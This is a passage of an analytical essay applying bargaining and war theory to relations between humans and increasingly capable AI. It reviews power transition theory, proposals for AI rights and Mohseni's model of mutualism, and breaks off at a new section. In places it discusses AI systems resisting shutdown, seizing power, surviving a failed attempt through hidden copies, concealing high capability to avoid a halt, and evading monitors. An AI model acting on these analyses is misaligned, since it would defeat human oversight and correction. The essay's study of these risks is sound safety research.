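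Goldstein also proposes creating symmetry deliberately. People could separate civilian from military AI, or publish a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if that city were destroyed. They might also give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. A territory would give both sides something to lose, but it would also give AI a secure base, and in Fearon's later model more territory means more bargaining power.

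His political proposals include property and contract rights for AI systems, which would make trade more valuable, and a place for them in democratic government, since democracies have almost never fought one another. He also suggests giving AI systems ties to existing states and building them in many different designs, which would make it harder for them to unite against people. The record of peace between democracies is weak evidence here, because humans ran all of those states. If each copy of an AI had a vote, a company could change the outcome of an election by buying more chips to run more copies, so giving AI systems the vote would create another way for the balance of power to shift.

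### What could make a promise credible

In the two-round example with w2 = 0.8, the AI could prevent an attack by giving humans all of the first round and promising them at least 44% of the second. But in the second round it could leave them only 18% without provoking a war, so breaking the promise would gain it 0.26. A larger penalty would deter it from doing so, but only if it couldn't escape the penalty by force, and by then it would win a war four times out of five. If the penalty were the loss of a deposit in a bank that humans control, the AI might be able to take the deposit back by force.

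Partial trust may not be enough either. If the AI promises humans half of the second round, they should accept only when they are more than 81% sure it will keep its promise.

A side can make a promise credible by giving up the means to break it, by letting someone else decide, or by changing what it wants. People can hardly change their own goals on purpose, but developers can retrain an AI. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) explores what AIs might do with such abilities. The model has two AIs, Alice and Bob. Before they bargain, each can commit itself to limits on how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. Each then follows a program that can depend on the other's program. For example, Alice's program might have her demand everything if she can prove that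 Bob would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

DiGiovanni lists several ways that AIs might make commitments. Interpretability tools could let one party check what another has committed to do. An AI might hand its decisions to a successor trained to bargain in a certain way, or developers might put norms of impartial bargaining into a document that outsiders can audit. Developers might also train an AI to have a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the AI really cares about.

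DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information. It therefore leaves out both of Fearon's explanations for war, though DiGiovanni doubts that adding them would greatly change which measures look most promising. Full credibility is a large assumption for a deal between AI and humans. If people can't understand a system well enough to judge its strength, they will probably struggle to verify that it will keep a promise. The AI would have a similar problem with people, because it can't inspect a government's intentions, and the next government could repeal a law that protected the AI.

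Credible commitments can also cause conflict. If Alice binds herself to take at least half and Bob binds himself to take 70%, they will fail to agree even though both would have preferred a compromise. Baliga and Sjöström quote Thomas Schelling's comparison with two people bargaining by letter, who each sign a final offer before the other's arrives and are then both stuck. Baliga and Sjöström show that if such commitments are easy to attempt, there is always some chance of war. DiGiovanni's conditional programs could avoid this by compromising when they meet a conflicting demand, but an AI that compromises too readily invites others to demand more.

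Short agreements require less trust than long ones. Baliga and Sjöström describe how a government and rebels might keep the peace through a series of brief deals, even though neither side could make a lasting promise. People and AI might do the same by renewing an agreement every year, with the AI compensating humans each time for the bargaining power they lose by waiting. In the example with yearly rounds, this would work for an AI that starts with a 20% chance of winning only if that chance rises by at most about 3.5 percentage points in the first year.

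## Where the comparison with rising and declining states fails

The theory of bargaining and preventive attack comes from the study of war between states, so the history of rising and declining states seems the obvious test of it. According to power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, war is most likely when a rising state dissatisfied with the existing order nears the strength of the leading state. People and increasingly capable AI seem to fit this description. If the comparison were good, we could use the historical frequency of war to roughly estimate the danger.

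### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The most quoted figure for how often a rising power and a ruling power go to war comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarises 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Allison named the pattern after the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that the rise of Athens and Sparta's fear of it made war inevitable.

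Even if Allison's 16 cases were a fair sample, which critics doubt, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. His project aimed to include every case, but the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power. The project relied on historians' judgements about which states were rising and which were ruling. A 2019 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs but not Prussia's challenge to Austria.

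Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, names peaceful cases that Allison left out. Germany overtook Russia economically, Japan overtook Britain, France and Germany, and China has since overtaken all five. Adding these nine pairs would lower the rate of war from 75% to 48%. Allison could reply that a country can have a larger economy without threatening to displace a ruling power. Chan also names wars missing from the list, such as the one between the United States and Spain in 1898, and adding those would raise the rate. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, thinks the problems of definition and selection are too serious for the list to support any prediction.

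The cases in the count also cover periods of different lengths. Allison treats the wars between the Hapsburgs and the Ottoman Empire, from 1526 to 1699, as one case. A 3% chance of war each year adds up to about 75% over 45 years, but the risk would be only 3% if the transition took one year.

Something other than the shift in power may also have caused the wars. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* notes that war followed in nine of the ten cases that involved alliances, but in only three of the other six. With so few cases, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time even if alliances made no difference. A 2016 article in Washington Monthly uses Richard Ned Lebow's data on 94 wars since 1648 to argue that wars cause power transitions, rather than the reverse. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for any of power transition theory's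 main predictions.

Power transition theorists make a more careful claim than Allison does. J. Patrick Rhamey defends them in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of an earlier book by Chan. He says that in the theory, war becomes more likely, but never certain, when two states are near parity or one is dissatisfied, and that research has consistently confirmed the effect of parity. In the same collection, Jack Levy agrees with Chan that wars and transitions each happen without the other, but adds that there could still be a strong statistical link between them.

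Levy also notes that the theorists haven't settled who starts these wars, or when. A challenger gaining strength should wait, which gives the leading state a reason to attack first. In his view, power transition theory "lacks a theory of bargaining", which Fearon and Powell supply. But their models focus on attacks by the declining side, and Rhamey cites research finding such attacks less likely than attacks by a challenger that has already overtaken the leader. Chan counts Germany's attacks on Russia in 1914 and 1941 as preventive, but the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from acquiring the atomic bomb. Leaders may refrain from preventive war more often than simple models predict.

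### A rival that people build

Leading states have rarely had much say in what their challengers wanted, whereas developers try to shape what an AI wants through training. The closest parallel may be the American occupation of Japan after 1945. The occupiers drafted a constitution that renounced war, and Japan became the world's second-largest economy without fighting the United States again. But Japan relied on American protection throughout, so the case is weak evidence about how an AI would behave once it no longer needed its developers.

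Developers have far more influence over AI than the occupiers had over Japan, which makes conflict less likely. Power transition theorists explain the peaceful transfer of leadership from Britain to the United States largely by American satisfaction with the existing order. Developers can try to train a similar satisfaction into an AI by raising α, the weight it gives to human welfare.

People can also stop AI's growth. In the earlier two-round example, peace with an AI whose chance of winning stays at 20% is worth up to 1.72 to people, compared with 1.44 from attacking it. Halting its growth would therefore be better than attacking even if people gave up benefits worth up to 0.28. They would have to rely on their own ability to enforce the halt, but not on the AI's promises.

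A model should therefore treat α and the growth path as partly under human control. Both kinds of control can fail. Training may produce the wrong aims without anyone noticing, and a halt restrains only the developers who comply with it. Human ownership of AI helps most while AI is still too weak to resist.

### No country and many copies

Unlike a state, an AI has no territory of its own. It runs in data centres that stand on human territory and draw electricity from human grids. As long as people can cut off that electricity, the AI's chance of prevailing, w, is lower, and an attempt to seize control is less attractive.

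The lack of territory may have the opposite effect later, because the two sides could lose very different amounts in a fight. The earlier models use the same d, the fraction of the resources that fighting destroys, for both. Suppose instead that people would lose a fraction d_H of the value of what they won, and the AI a fraction d_A. The width of the bargaining range is then

w × d_A + (1 − w) × d_H

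If people would lose 30% in a war and the AI nothing, the range of deals both sides prefer to war is 24 percentage points wide when the AI has a 20% chance of winning, but only 6 points wide when it has an 80% chance. With a range that narrow, a small disagreement about the odds could cause a war. If the AI relied on the same grids and factories as people, its own losses (d_A) would also be large, and the range would stay wide as its chance of winning rose.

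States can't copy their populations either. If an AI's workforce doubles when someone connects more chips, its power can jump, which makes a bargain harder to keep. Saved copies can also make shutdown less final. Suppose people keep a copy of every system they switch off and promptly restart half of them. A 10% risk of shutdown then counts as roughly 5%, and in Saklakov's model the chance of success needed to justify a costless attempt to seize power rises from 9% to 17%.

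Hidden copies make conflict more likely, because an AI could survive a failed attempt to gain power. Saklakov's model assumes that failure or shutdown leaves the AI with nothing, so that assumption would need to change. In his main example, the AI needs a 51% chance of success for conflict to be worthwhile. If survival made failure worth 20 periods of reward, it would need 38%.

### Passing through parity

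Power transition theorists say parity begins when the challenger has 80% of the leader's power. A challenger that gains 3% a year on the leader takes about 15 years to go from 80% to 125% of the leader's power, at which point the old leader has 80% of the challenger's. An AI side whose relative strength doubled every year would take about eight months.

A fast transition is safer if danger depends on time spent near parity, but the bargaining models imply that it is more dangerous. With m = 3, crossing this band raises the AI's chance of winning from 34% to 66%. That 32-point rise is far larger than the lasting jump of about 11 points that could cause war in the earlier example with very patient sides.

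The bargaining argument seems the stronger of the two because it explains why a shift in power should be dangerous. But it assumes that people see the jump coming and can act in time. A government that needs a year to decide on an attack would miss an eight-month window. Speed therefore makes war more likely if people foresee the change, and otherwise favors a transfer of power without war. To capture this, a model needs a delay between noticing a change and responding to it.

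### Mixed sides and unfamiliar minds

Chan stresses that coalitions fought the world wars, and that Britain won although it was weaker than Germany in some respects. Contests involving AI could mix the sides even more, since two rival states would each have people and AI systems working for them. That makes a war of humanity against AI less likely, but states could still fight each other. In a model of such a war, w is the chance that a coalition wins, and the people and AI systems in the winning coalition must still divide power between themselves. Whether AI systems would unite across national lines is a separate question. In their introduction to *AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024), a forum on AI and international relations, Baele and Bukhari judge that AI seems to sharpen existing rivalries more than it upsets the international system.

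In the same forum, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne compares human and artificial decision-making. His comparison bears on the motives that theories of war take for granted, though he is not describing a war between humans and AI. Human intelligence evolved partly under the threat of violence between groups, and people judge one another's intentions through emotion and social instinct. Current AI has no inborn drive to survive or reproduce.

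In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow concludes from his data that rising and leading states have gone to war for standing far more often than for security or material gain. If he is right and AI systems don't care about standing, conflict is less likely than the historical record suggests, though people would still care about theirs. A model would therefore need separate motives for each side. Instrumental convergence could still lead an AI without any inborn drive to resist being switched off, so Payne's contrast removes less of the danger than it may seem to.

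Payne once expected AI to be good at tactics but poor at strategy, which depends on understanding other minds. Language models made him reconsider, even though GPT-3 gave him conflicting advice about submarines and surface ships when he asked twice. AI's more recent results in persuasion and forecasting suggest that this weakness is shrinking. But Goldstein suggests that people and AI may reason differently. If so, they may still misread each other, which would make conflict more likely. The model should therefore not assume that both sides estimate w in the same way.

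### When control causes fear

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks the best-known writers on AI risk have overlooked this kind of fear. They worry that an AI will pursue its assigned objective in an unexpected and harmful way. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025), he argues that an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If each side were vulnerable to the other, the result could be all-out war. Attempts to control the AI might then cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent.

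Totschnig's 2023 conference abstract lists the prisoner's dilemma among its keywords. In that game, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In the earlier game of trust, peace was also stable. Vulnerability alone doesn't determine which game applies. Nuclear powers have been vulnerable to one another for decades without all-out war, partly because each could still retaliate after an attack. The danger is greatest if a first strike would destroy the other side's ability to retaliate.

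Saklakov's model supports part of Totschnig's warning, because an AI facing a higher risk of shutdown would try to seize power at a lower chance of success. But limiting an AI's access can make an attempt less likely to succeed without threatening a cooperative AI, so the warning applies much more to frequent precautionary shutdowns than to control in general.

### Other historical comparisons

States are only one possible reference class (a set of past cases used to predict a new one), and other comparisons lead to quite different expectations.

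| Reference class | What it predicts | Main mismatch with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutions | Rulers fall when those who carry out their orders stop obeying | Rulers can't retrain or copy their soldiers |
| Colonial conquest | A smaller side with better technology can subdue a larger population | Colonisers came from outside, and their victims hadn't built them |
| Wealth of firms and nations | Shares become very unequal, but trade continues | AI wealth could grow much faster, and weak owners need someone to protect their property |
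| Relations between species | The weaker side loses its habitat without any war or bargain | Other species didn't design humans and can't negotiate with them |

In a revolution, as in an AI takeover, the challengers may already work inside the institutions they overturn. In 1917 the tsar's government collapsed within days once soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds. By this comparison, the danger depends less on how capable AI is than on how much policing, administration and military work people have handed to it.

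In his conclusion to the forum, the diplomat Eugenio Garcia notes that technological superiority helped Europeans subjugate large populations. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay, argues that smarter and better organised newcomers tend to remake a domain to suit themselves. Its author later agreed that it should have included successful defences. Ethiopia, for example, defeated an invading Italian army in 1896, and Japan industrialised quickly enough to avoid colonisation. Listing only conquests has much the same flaw as leaving the peaceful cases out of a list of transitions. Conquerors also relied on divisions among their opponents, as Cortés did when he fought the Aztecs with thousands of indigenous allies.

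The comparison with wealth makes violence look less likely. Suppose AI systems own 1% of the world's wealth, and their holdings grow by 20% a year while people's grow by 3%. After about 30 years, AI would own half of all wealth, but people would be 2.4 times as rich as at the start. They would have lost much of their relative power without becoming poor. This outcome requires that AI either respects property rights or cannot overturn them.

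The comparison with other species is the bleakest. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes the danger to vastly superior intelligence rather than malice. Some critics of the bargaining approach compare such an AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, because nobody can negotiate with either. Animals of different species form partnerships, but only when each has something the other needs.

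In the models, this is the case where w is close to 1, fighting costs the AI almost nothing and θ, its independence from human labour, is also close to 1. Open conflict becomes unlikely because people can't put up a serious fight. What they receive then depends on α instead of their bargaining position. Suppose the AI divides all resources so as to maximise

(1 − α) × its own share + α × ln(people's share)

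With the logarithm, each extra unit of resources matters less to people the more they have. The AI then leaves them a share of α/(1 − α), or about 1% when α is 0.01. That might be plenty if the AI's resources extended far beyond the Earth. If the AI instead valued people's welfare in proportion to their share, it would leave them nothing whenever α was below 0.5. A small concern for people could therefore be enough or almost worthless, depending on its form.

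### The logic of commitment

The commitment problem arises when fighting would waste something both sides value, relative power is shifting, and nothing would stop the stronger side from breaking its promises later. It doesn't require countries, armies or a history of rivalry, so these conditions could hold between people and AI even if every war on Allison's list had some other cause.

One of his peaceful cases shows how the third condition can fail. In 1494 Portugal and Spain agreed on a line dividing the overseas lands each could claim. They kept the agreement even after exploration showed that Spain had the far better share of the Americas. According to the Belfer Center, neither could easily fight another war, and the pope could threaten both monarchs with excommunication, which would have damaged their legitimacy. People and AI have no outside authority that both would fear, though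 courts could play part of that role while people still control the means of enforcement.

It is therefore worth estimating how far and how fast w will shift, how much each side would lose in a fight, and how a deal could be enforced. Using the historical rate of war instead could be dangerous. Chan warns that talk of a coming clash between China and the United States may be self-fulfilling. In the earlier game of trust, a 7% chance that the AI would fight was enough to justify striking first. Anyone who used Allison's 75% in that game would recommend an attack, and an AI that expected one would have a reason to fight.

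## What humans can offer or withhold as AI needs them less

People have less to fear from a stronger AI if it gains more by working with them than by taking over. Saklakov's model leaves this out, because its AI earns as much after a takeover as before. If an AI could produce only a fraction θ of its full output without people, a takeover in the main example would be worth 99θr before costs, compared with about 50r for cooperating. An AI with θ below about 0.51 would therefore gain more by cooperating, even if a takeover were free and certain to succeed.

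This protection weakens as θ rises. Several writers still expect trade or law to keep people well off, even if AI becomes far more capable than humans and doesn't care about them.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the case for trade in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people can. But whoever does a task best may have something more valuable to do, so they aren't always the right one to do it. Economists say that whoever gives up least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it.

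In Smith's example, an AI using one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the computing power for medicine means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human, even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

This works because computing power is limited and human labour doesn't use any. It still works with more chips, as long as AI has more valuable things to do. Energy is different, because people and AI both need it. If the energy that keeps a person alive for a year would earn an AI's owner $50,000, and the person's work is worth $30,000, the owner can outbid the person for that energy. Similarly, horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the land and human effort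 needed to keep them were worth more elsewhere.

Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit on AI, because chip factories are very expensive and their cost has doubled about every four years. But when he reposted the essay in 2026, he said one could read it as an argument for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that AI might demand ownership of its own means of production.

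*On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, an online essay, points out that comparative advantage doesn't ensure that there are enough jobs or that they pay above any given level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* adds that it doesn't specify who receives the gains. Both sides can benefit from a trade even if one of them is much worse off than it was before the other arrived.

### Living on property

People whose work is worth little might still live well on what they own. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees care more about low prices and neighbours who respect their property than about whether the locals share their values or want their skills. In a vast, rich economy, Hanson expects human "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place, as long as robots keep the peace with people through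 the same law they use among themselves.

He considers a problem with this plan in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. Even if everyone obeys the law, richer neighbours can outbid you for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view, so you would be better off with neighbours who preferred mountains. By this reasoning, an AI with strange goals could be a better neighbour than one with human tastes, unless its goals required the land and energy that people need.

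One reader of Hanson's first post asked why engineers shouldn't give robots other good values too if they could make them value obeying the law. If engineers can't make robots value obeying the law, people need some other reason to expect powerful robots to obey it.

### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose creating such a reason by giving AI systems legal rights. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. The company would want to replace an AI whose goals only partly matched its own, and the AI would want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the human payoff first.

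| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans do not attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be shut down would help little, because people would lose roughly as much as the AI gained, and they would have a reason to withdraw the right later.

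Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. A contract not to overthrow humanity would be worthless, since a successful rebellion would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

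The calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If each side values the next deal at β times the present one, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − β), which is more than 5,000 only when β is above 0.9994. Sides that make a deal every day can meet this condition even if they value next year's gains at only about 80% of this year's, but sides that make one deal a year almost certainly can't.

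As in the earlier game of trust, both peace and conflict are stable. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, it should trade unless it puts that chance above 83%. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help here too, by showing that people intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade see less conflict between them today. In such cases each community sells something the other wants, whereas an AI might eventually want nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then fail, but they expect this to happen later than most people think. An AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers,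 to free the chips for better uses. But an AI that was short of energy would prefer not to use it to keep people alive.

Rights could even bring that point closer by helping an AI accumulate resources. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to these rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. They would not give AI systems a right to privacy or to copy themselves. An AI with property could be fined, and they would base each fine on how much the offence helped the AI escape human control, since the offence might not have caused any harm yet.

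This game probably needs more than two players. A laboratory, its government and a rival laboratory would each lose something different if someone shut down the same AI. Early on, an AI may depend on its laboratory's engineers, while the laboratory depends on the AI's income. A successful attack might then have a payoff of only 2,000 for either of them, and peace would be stable if both expected it, even without new rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that the first very capable AI might discourage investment in others, and that its copies might share goals and coordinate. Treating AI as one player may therefore be accurate, but their reply doesn't justify treating humans as one player.

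### A model of what people receive

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether people and AI could have a lasting mutualism, the biological term for a relationship between species that benefits both. Mohseni compares peace with the world before AI, whereas most models of conflict between people and AI compare it with war.

The model divides one unit of resources. Let y be the human share, which leaves 1 − y for the AI. (Mohseni uses other letters for some of these quantities.) Human welfare is

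1 − e^(−gy)

where g is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and g was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. Mohseni calls this the pre-AI baseline. If AI makes resources in human hands ten times as productive, a tenth of the resources gives people the same welfare, because g × y is 1 again.

The AI's goal output is the amount it achieves of whatever it wants. With full human cooperation this is κ(1 − y), where κ is its capability, measured as goal output per unit of resources. Cooperation requires that people receive enough to keep working and to maintain the institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. If they receive less, the AI's goal output falls to θκ(1 − y). The AI's overall payoff is

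(1 − α) × goal output + α × human welfare

The first case is an AI that cares nothing for people (α = 0). It can get θκ by taking everything and working alone, or κ(1 − y) by giving people a share y. It gains from the deal only if y is less than 1 − θ. If g is 10, people need a share of at least 10% to be as well off as before. Trade alone can therefore keep them that well off only while θ is below 0.9, assuming that 10% is also enough to keep them working. At θ = 0.5, any human share between 10% and 50% benefits both sides. At θ = 0.95, the AI would give up at most 5%, which is less than people need.

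Capability cancels out of this condition because κ multiplies both what the AI can do alone and what it can do with help. A very capable AI could therefore keep trading with people on good terms if it still needed them enough. Comparative advantage implies only that θ is below 1. People stay as well off as before only if what they add is also worth more to the AI than the share of resources they need.

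People can also obtain a share by threatening to destroy some of the AI's output. If they could destroy a fraction L of its maximum goal output when bargaining failed, the AI would give up as much as 1 − θ + L. Suppose the AI is fully independent and people can destroy 20 units of its output. At κ = 100, this is a fifth of the total, and the AI would rather give people the tenth they need than lose that fifth. At κ = 1,000, it is a fiftieth, so the threat is too weak to secure a tenth. Mohseni doesn't count an arrangement based on threats alone as mutualism, since the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

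### A fair bargain that leaves people worse off

People may not receive the share they need even while the AI depends on them. Bargaining protects each side only from doing worse than its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. For people, this can be far below the pre-AI baseline, because without a deal they may lose a war, or lose land, energy and materials to a stronger competitor.

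Suppose people would lose half of their old welfare if bargaining failed. With g at 10, they would accept any share above 3.8%, although they need 10% to be as well off as before. If a 5% share were enough to keep them working, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them about 5%. They would accept and end up with 62% of their old welfare. This could happen even at θ = 0, when the AI could produce nothing without them. A strike would ruin the AI, but people would lose too much from a breakdown to hold out for more.

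Bargaining power matters a great deal in Mohseni's calculations. In one illustrative path, a deal that benefited people was possible until θ reached about 0.67, but because the AI's bargaining power was also rising, people fell below their old welfare when θ was only about 0.34. In a search over 16,384 parameter combinations, a mutually beneficial trade existed in 62% of cases, but people did better than before AI in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni searched and are not probabilities.

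Competition between AI systems would help people. If two systems bid for human cooperation, they would raise the human share to 1 − θ, the full value of what people add. That value still falls to zero as θ approaches 1, and copies of the same model might not bid against each other.

### How much the AI would have to care

At θ = 1, without threats, people are as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Giving them a tenth of the resources costs the AI κ/10 in goal output and adds 0.63 to human welfare. The AI gains from this only if

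0.63α > (1 − α)κ/10

The table shows how large α must be when g is 10. The middle column applies to any way of bargaining.

| Capability κ | Minimum α | Minimum α if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The exact figures mean little by themselves, because α depends on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goals. Mohseni's claim is about the trend. As κ grows, the AI must care about people almost to the exclusion of its own goal.

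The trend comes from what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. It requires that, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people at the share that restores their old welfare. In the earlier example with logarithmic welfare, where the AI didn't value resources more as it became more capable, an α of 0.01 was enough to leave people 1% of the resources. If it did value them more, leaving people 10% would require an α of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99 at the three levels in the table. The form of the AI's concern for people therefore makes little difference to this result once κ is large.

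If human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the minimum α stops rising. At κ = 1,000 and g = 1,000, people need only a thousandth of the resources, and the minimum α is 0.61 again, or 0.73 if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. In Mohseni's search, 42% of cases required an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and no cases required one that high when the value didn't grow.

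An AI may also care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction, that tracks welfare imperfectly. If only half of its concern for people is for their actual welfare, an AI with an α of 0.90 bargains like one with an α of 0.82.

People might also want to keep the power to correct the AI, which matters more for disempowerment than their consumption does. Mohseni models this case with an AI whose goal is bounded, so the result doesn't depend on insatiable goals. In the model, the AI must care more about people to accept oversight that works better. Suppose control makes up 30% of what people value, no gain in consumption could make up for losing it entirely, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. The AI would need an α of at least 0.25 to leave people in control if full control gave them a 10% chance of correcting it, and at least 0.70 if the chance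 were 70%.

### Stopping before AI becomes independent

Mohseni adds a second period to study the transition. After the first period, people can halt development and keep the deal they have, or let the AI become more capable and independent, then bargain again. They halt if they expect the second deal to be worse for them. A halt may waste gains that both sides could have shared. This is Fearon and Powell's commitment problem again, except that people stop the AI's growth instead of starting a war.

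Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, where κ rises from 2 to 100, people make a wasteful halt in 65% of the possible second-period situations if α is 0, 86% if it is 0.8, 43% if it is 0.99, and none once it reaches 0.998. A moderately aligned AI gives people such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by going on. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt development, because later terms will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

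Mohseni also shows that both aligned and misaligned AIs will hide high capability if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, hiding it takes little effort and is hard to detect, and highly capable AIs are not too common.

### Which AI systems spread

An AI uses resources when it cares for people. If systems that keep more resources grow faster, those that care will fall behind unless something penalises the others. The penalty might come from monitors, from developers who retire a system, or from customers who stop using it.

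Suppose aligned systems give people 10% of what they have, while misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned system 30% of the time and take half of its resources, it loses 15% on average. That is more than aligned systems give, so misaligned systems die out. If better concealment cuts the detection rate to 15%, the average loss falls to 7.5%, and misaligned systems take over.

The position is less secure if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. If the detection rate is 30% when all the monitors are aligned, misaligned systems still die out when they are rare. But once they make up more than a third of the population, too few aligned monitors remain to stop them from taking over. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

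One generous AI can't solve the problem for long. An AI that cares about people benefits when another AI supports them, so each prefers to leave that support to others. The most caring systems give up resources to support people, so they grow more slowly than the rest and control a shrinking share of the economy. This result relies on Mohseni's assumption that growth depends on the resources a system keeps. If customers and developers decide which systems spread, generosity toward people could be an advantage.

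### Who holds the leverage

An AI may depend completely on an input without having to give much in return. If several similar groups of people can supply it, they will undercut one another until whoever supplies it is no better off than with no deal. The AI's dependence helps people only if they control something it can't get elsewhere, or if the suppliers bargain together.

In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and their supply chain. Even without any alignment, this group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. To stay better off, everyone else needs alignment of α = 0.81 at θ = 0.5 and α = 0.96 at θ = 0.9. Most of this gap comes from assuming that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. If they had the small group's bargaining power and losses, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. In both cases, control over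 chips protects the whole population only if those who hold it use it for everyone's benefit.

### What Mohseni assumes

Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent and proves what happens if it does. He also assumes that as AI grows more capable, its bargaining power will increase, people will have more to lose from a breakdown, and the losses they can impose will shrink relative to what AI can produce. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case θ might never reach 1.

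Forecasts of independence are uncertain. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years AI systems could survive and multiply indefinitely without people. She explains in an Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, that such systems would have to run the mines, factories and robots that sustain them. This milestone differs from θ = 1. AI systems might be able to survive a plague that killed everyone but produce only a third as much without people, so they would still gain a lot from human cooperation. A better indicator for the model would be how much AI production would fall without human labour, chips and power. Mohseni urges people to monitor this kind of dependence as well as capability.

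### Objections to the model

Some very unequal partners in nature have stayed together. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from free-living bacteria, and most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domesticated animals that remain useful survive on their owners' terms, which is not what people hope for from AI.

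Others object that growth will make people easy to support. Mohseni agrees that growth lowers the alignment required, as the example with g = 1,000 shows. But an AI that is independent, safe from human threats and indifferent to people still loses something by supporting them, however little. People's need for resources would also have to fall as quickly as the AI found new uses for those resources. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy each person needs, but only up to a point.

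An AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep their old welfare but lose the benefits of the relationship. This is true only if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people use. An AI that bought up farmland and power stations could leave people worse off without attacking them.

The objection from institutions is harder to answer. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni says, α becomes the weight that its controllers give to everyone else. If AI has goals of its own, Salib and Goldstein's contracts weaken as the gains from trade disappear. A law that still protected people after that would have to be enforced either by another AI, whose concern for people would then matter, or by a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

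This reply doesn't fully answer Hanson's argument, because he expects AI systems to need property law among themselves. If taking human property made their own property less secure, the resulting loss would work like L in the model. It would also grow with the AI economy, whereas the damage people can do matters less as AI produces more. At θ = 1 and g = 10, people would keep their old welfare if undermining the law reduced AI systems' output by more than a tenth. Mohseni's main results can't test this because they treat AI as a single party. The protection would fail if AI systems could take from people without making their own property seem less secure, as colonial governments often did when they upheld settlers' property rights and ignored those of the people whose land they had taken.

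## Whether AI systems would act as one side

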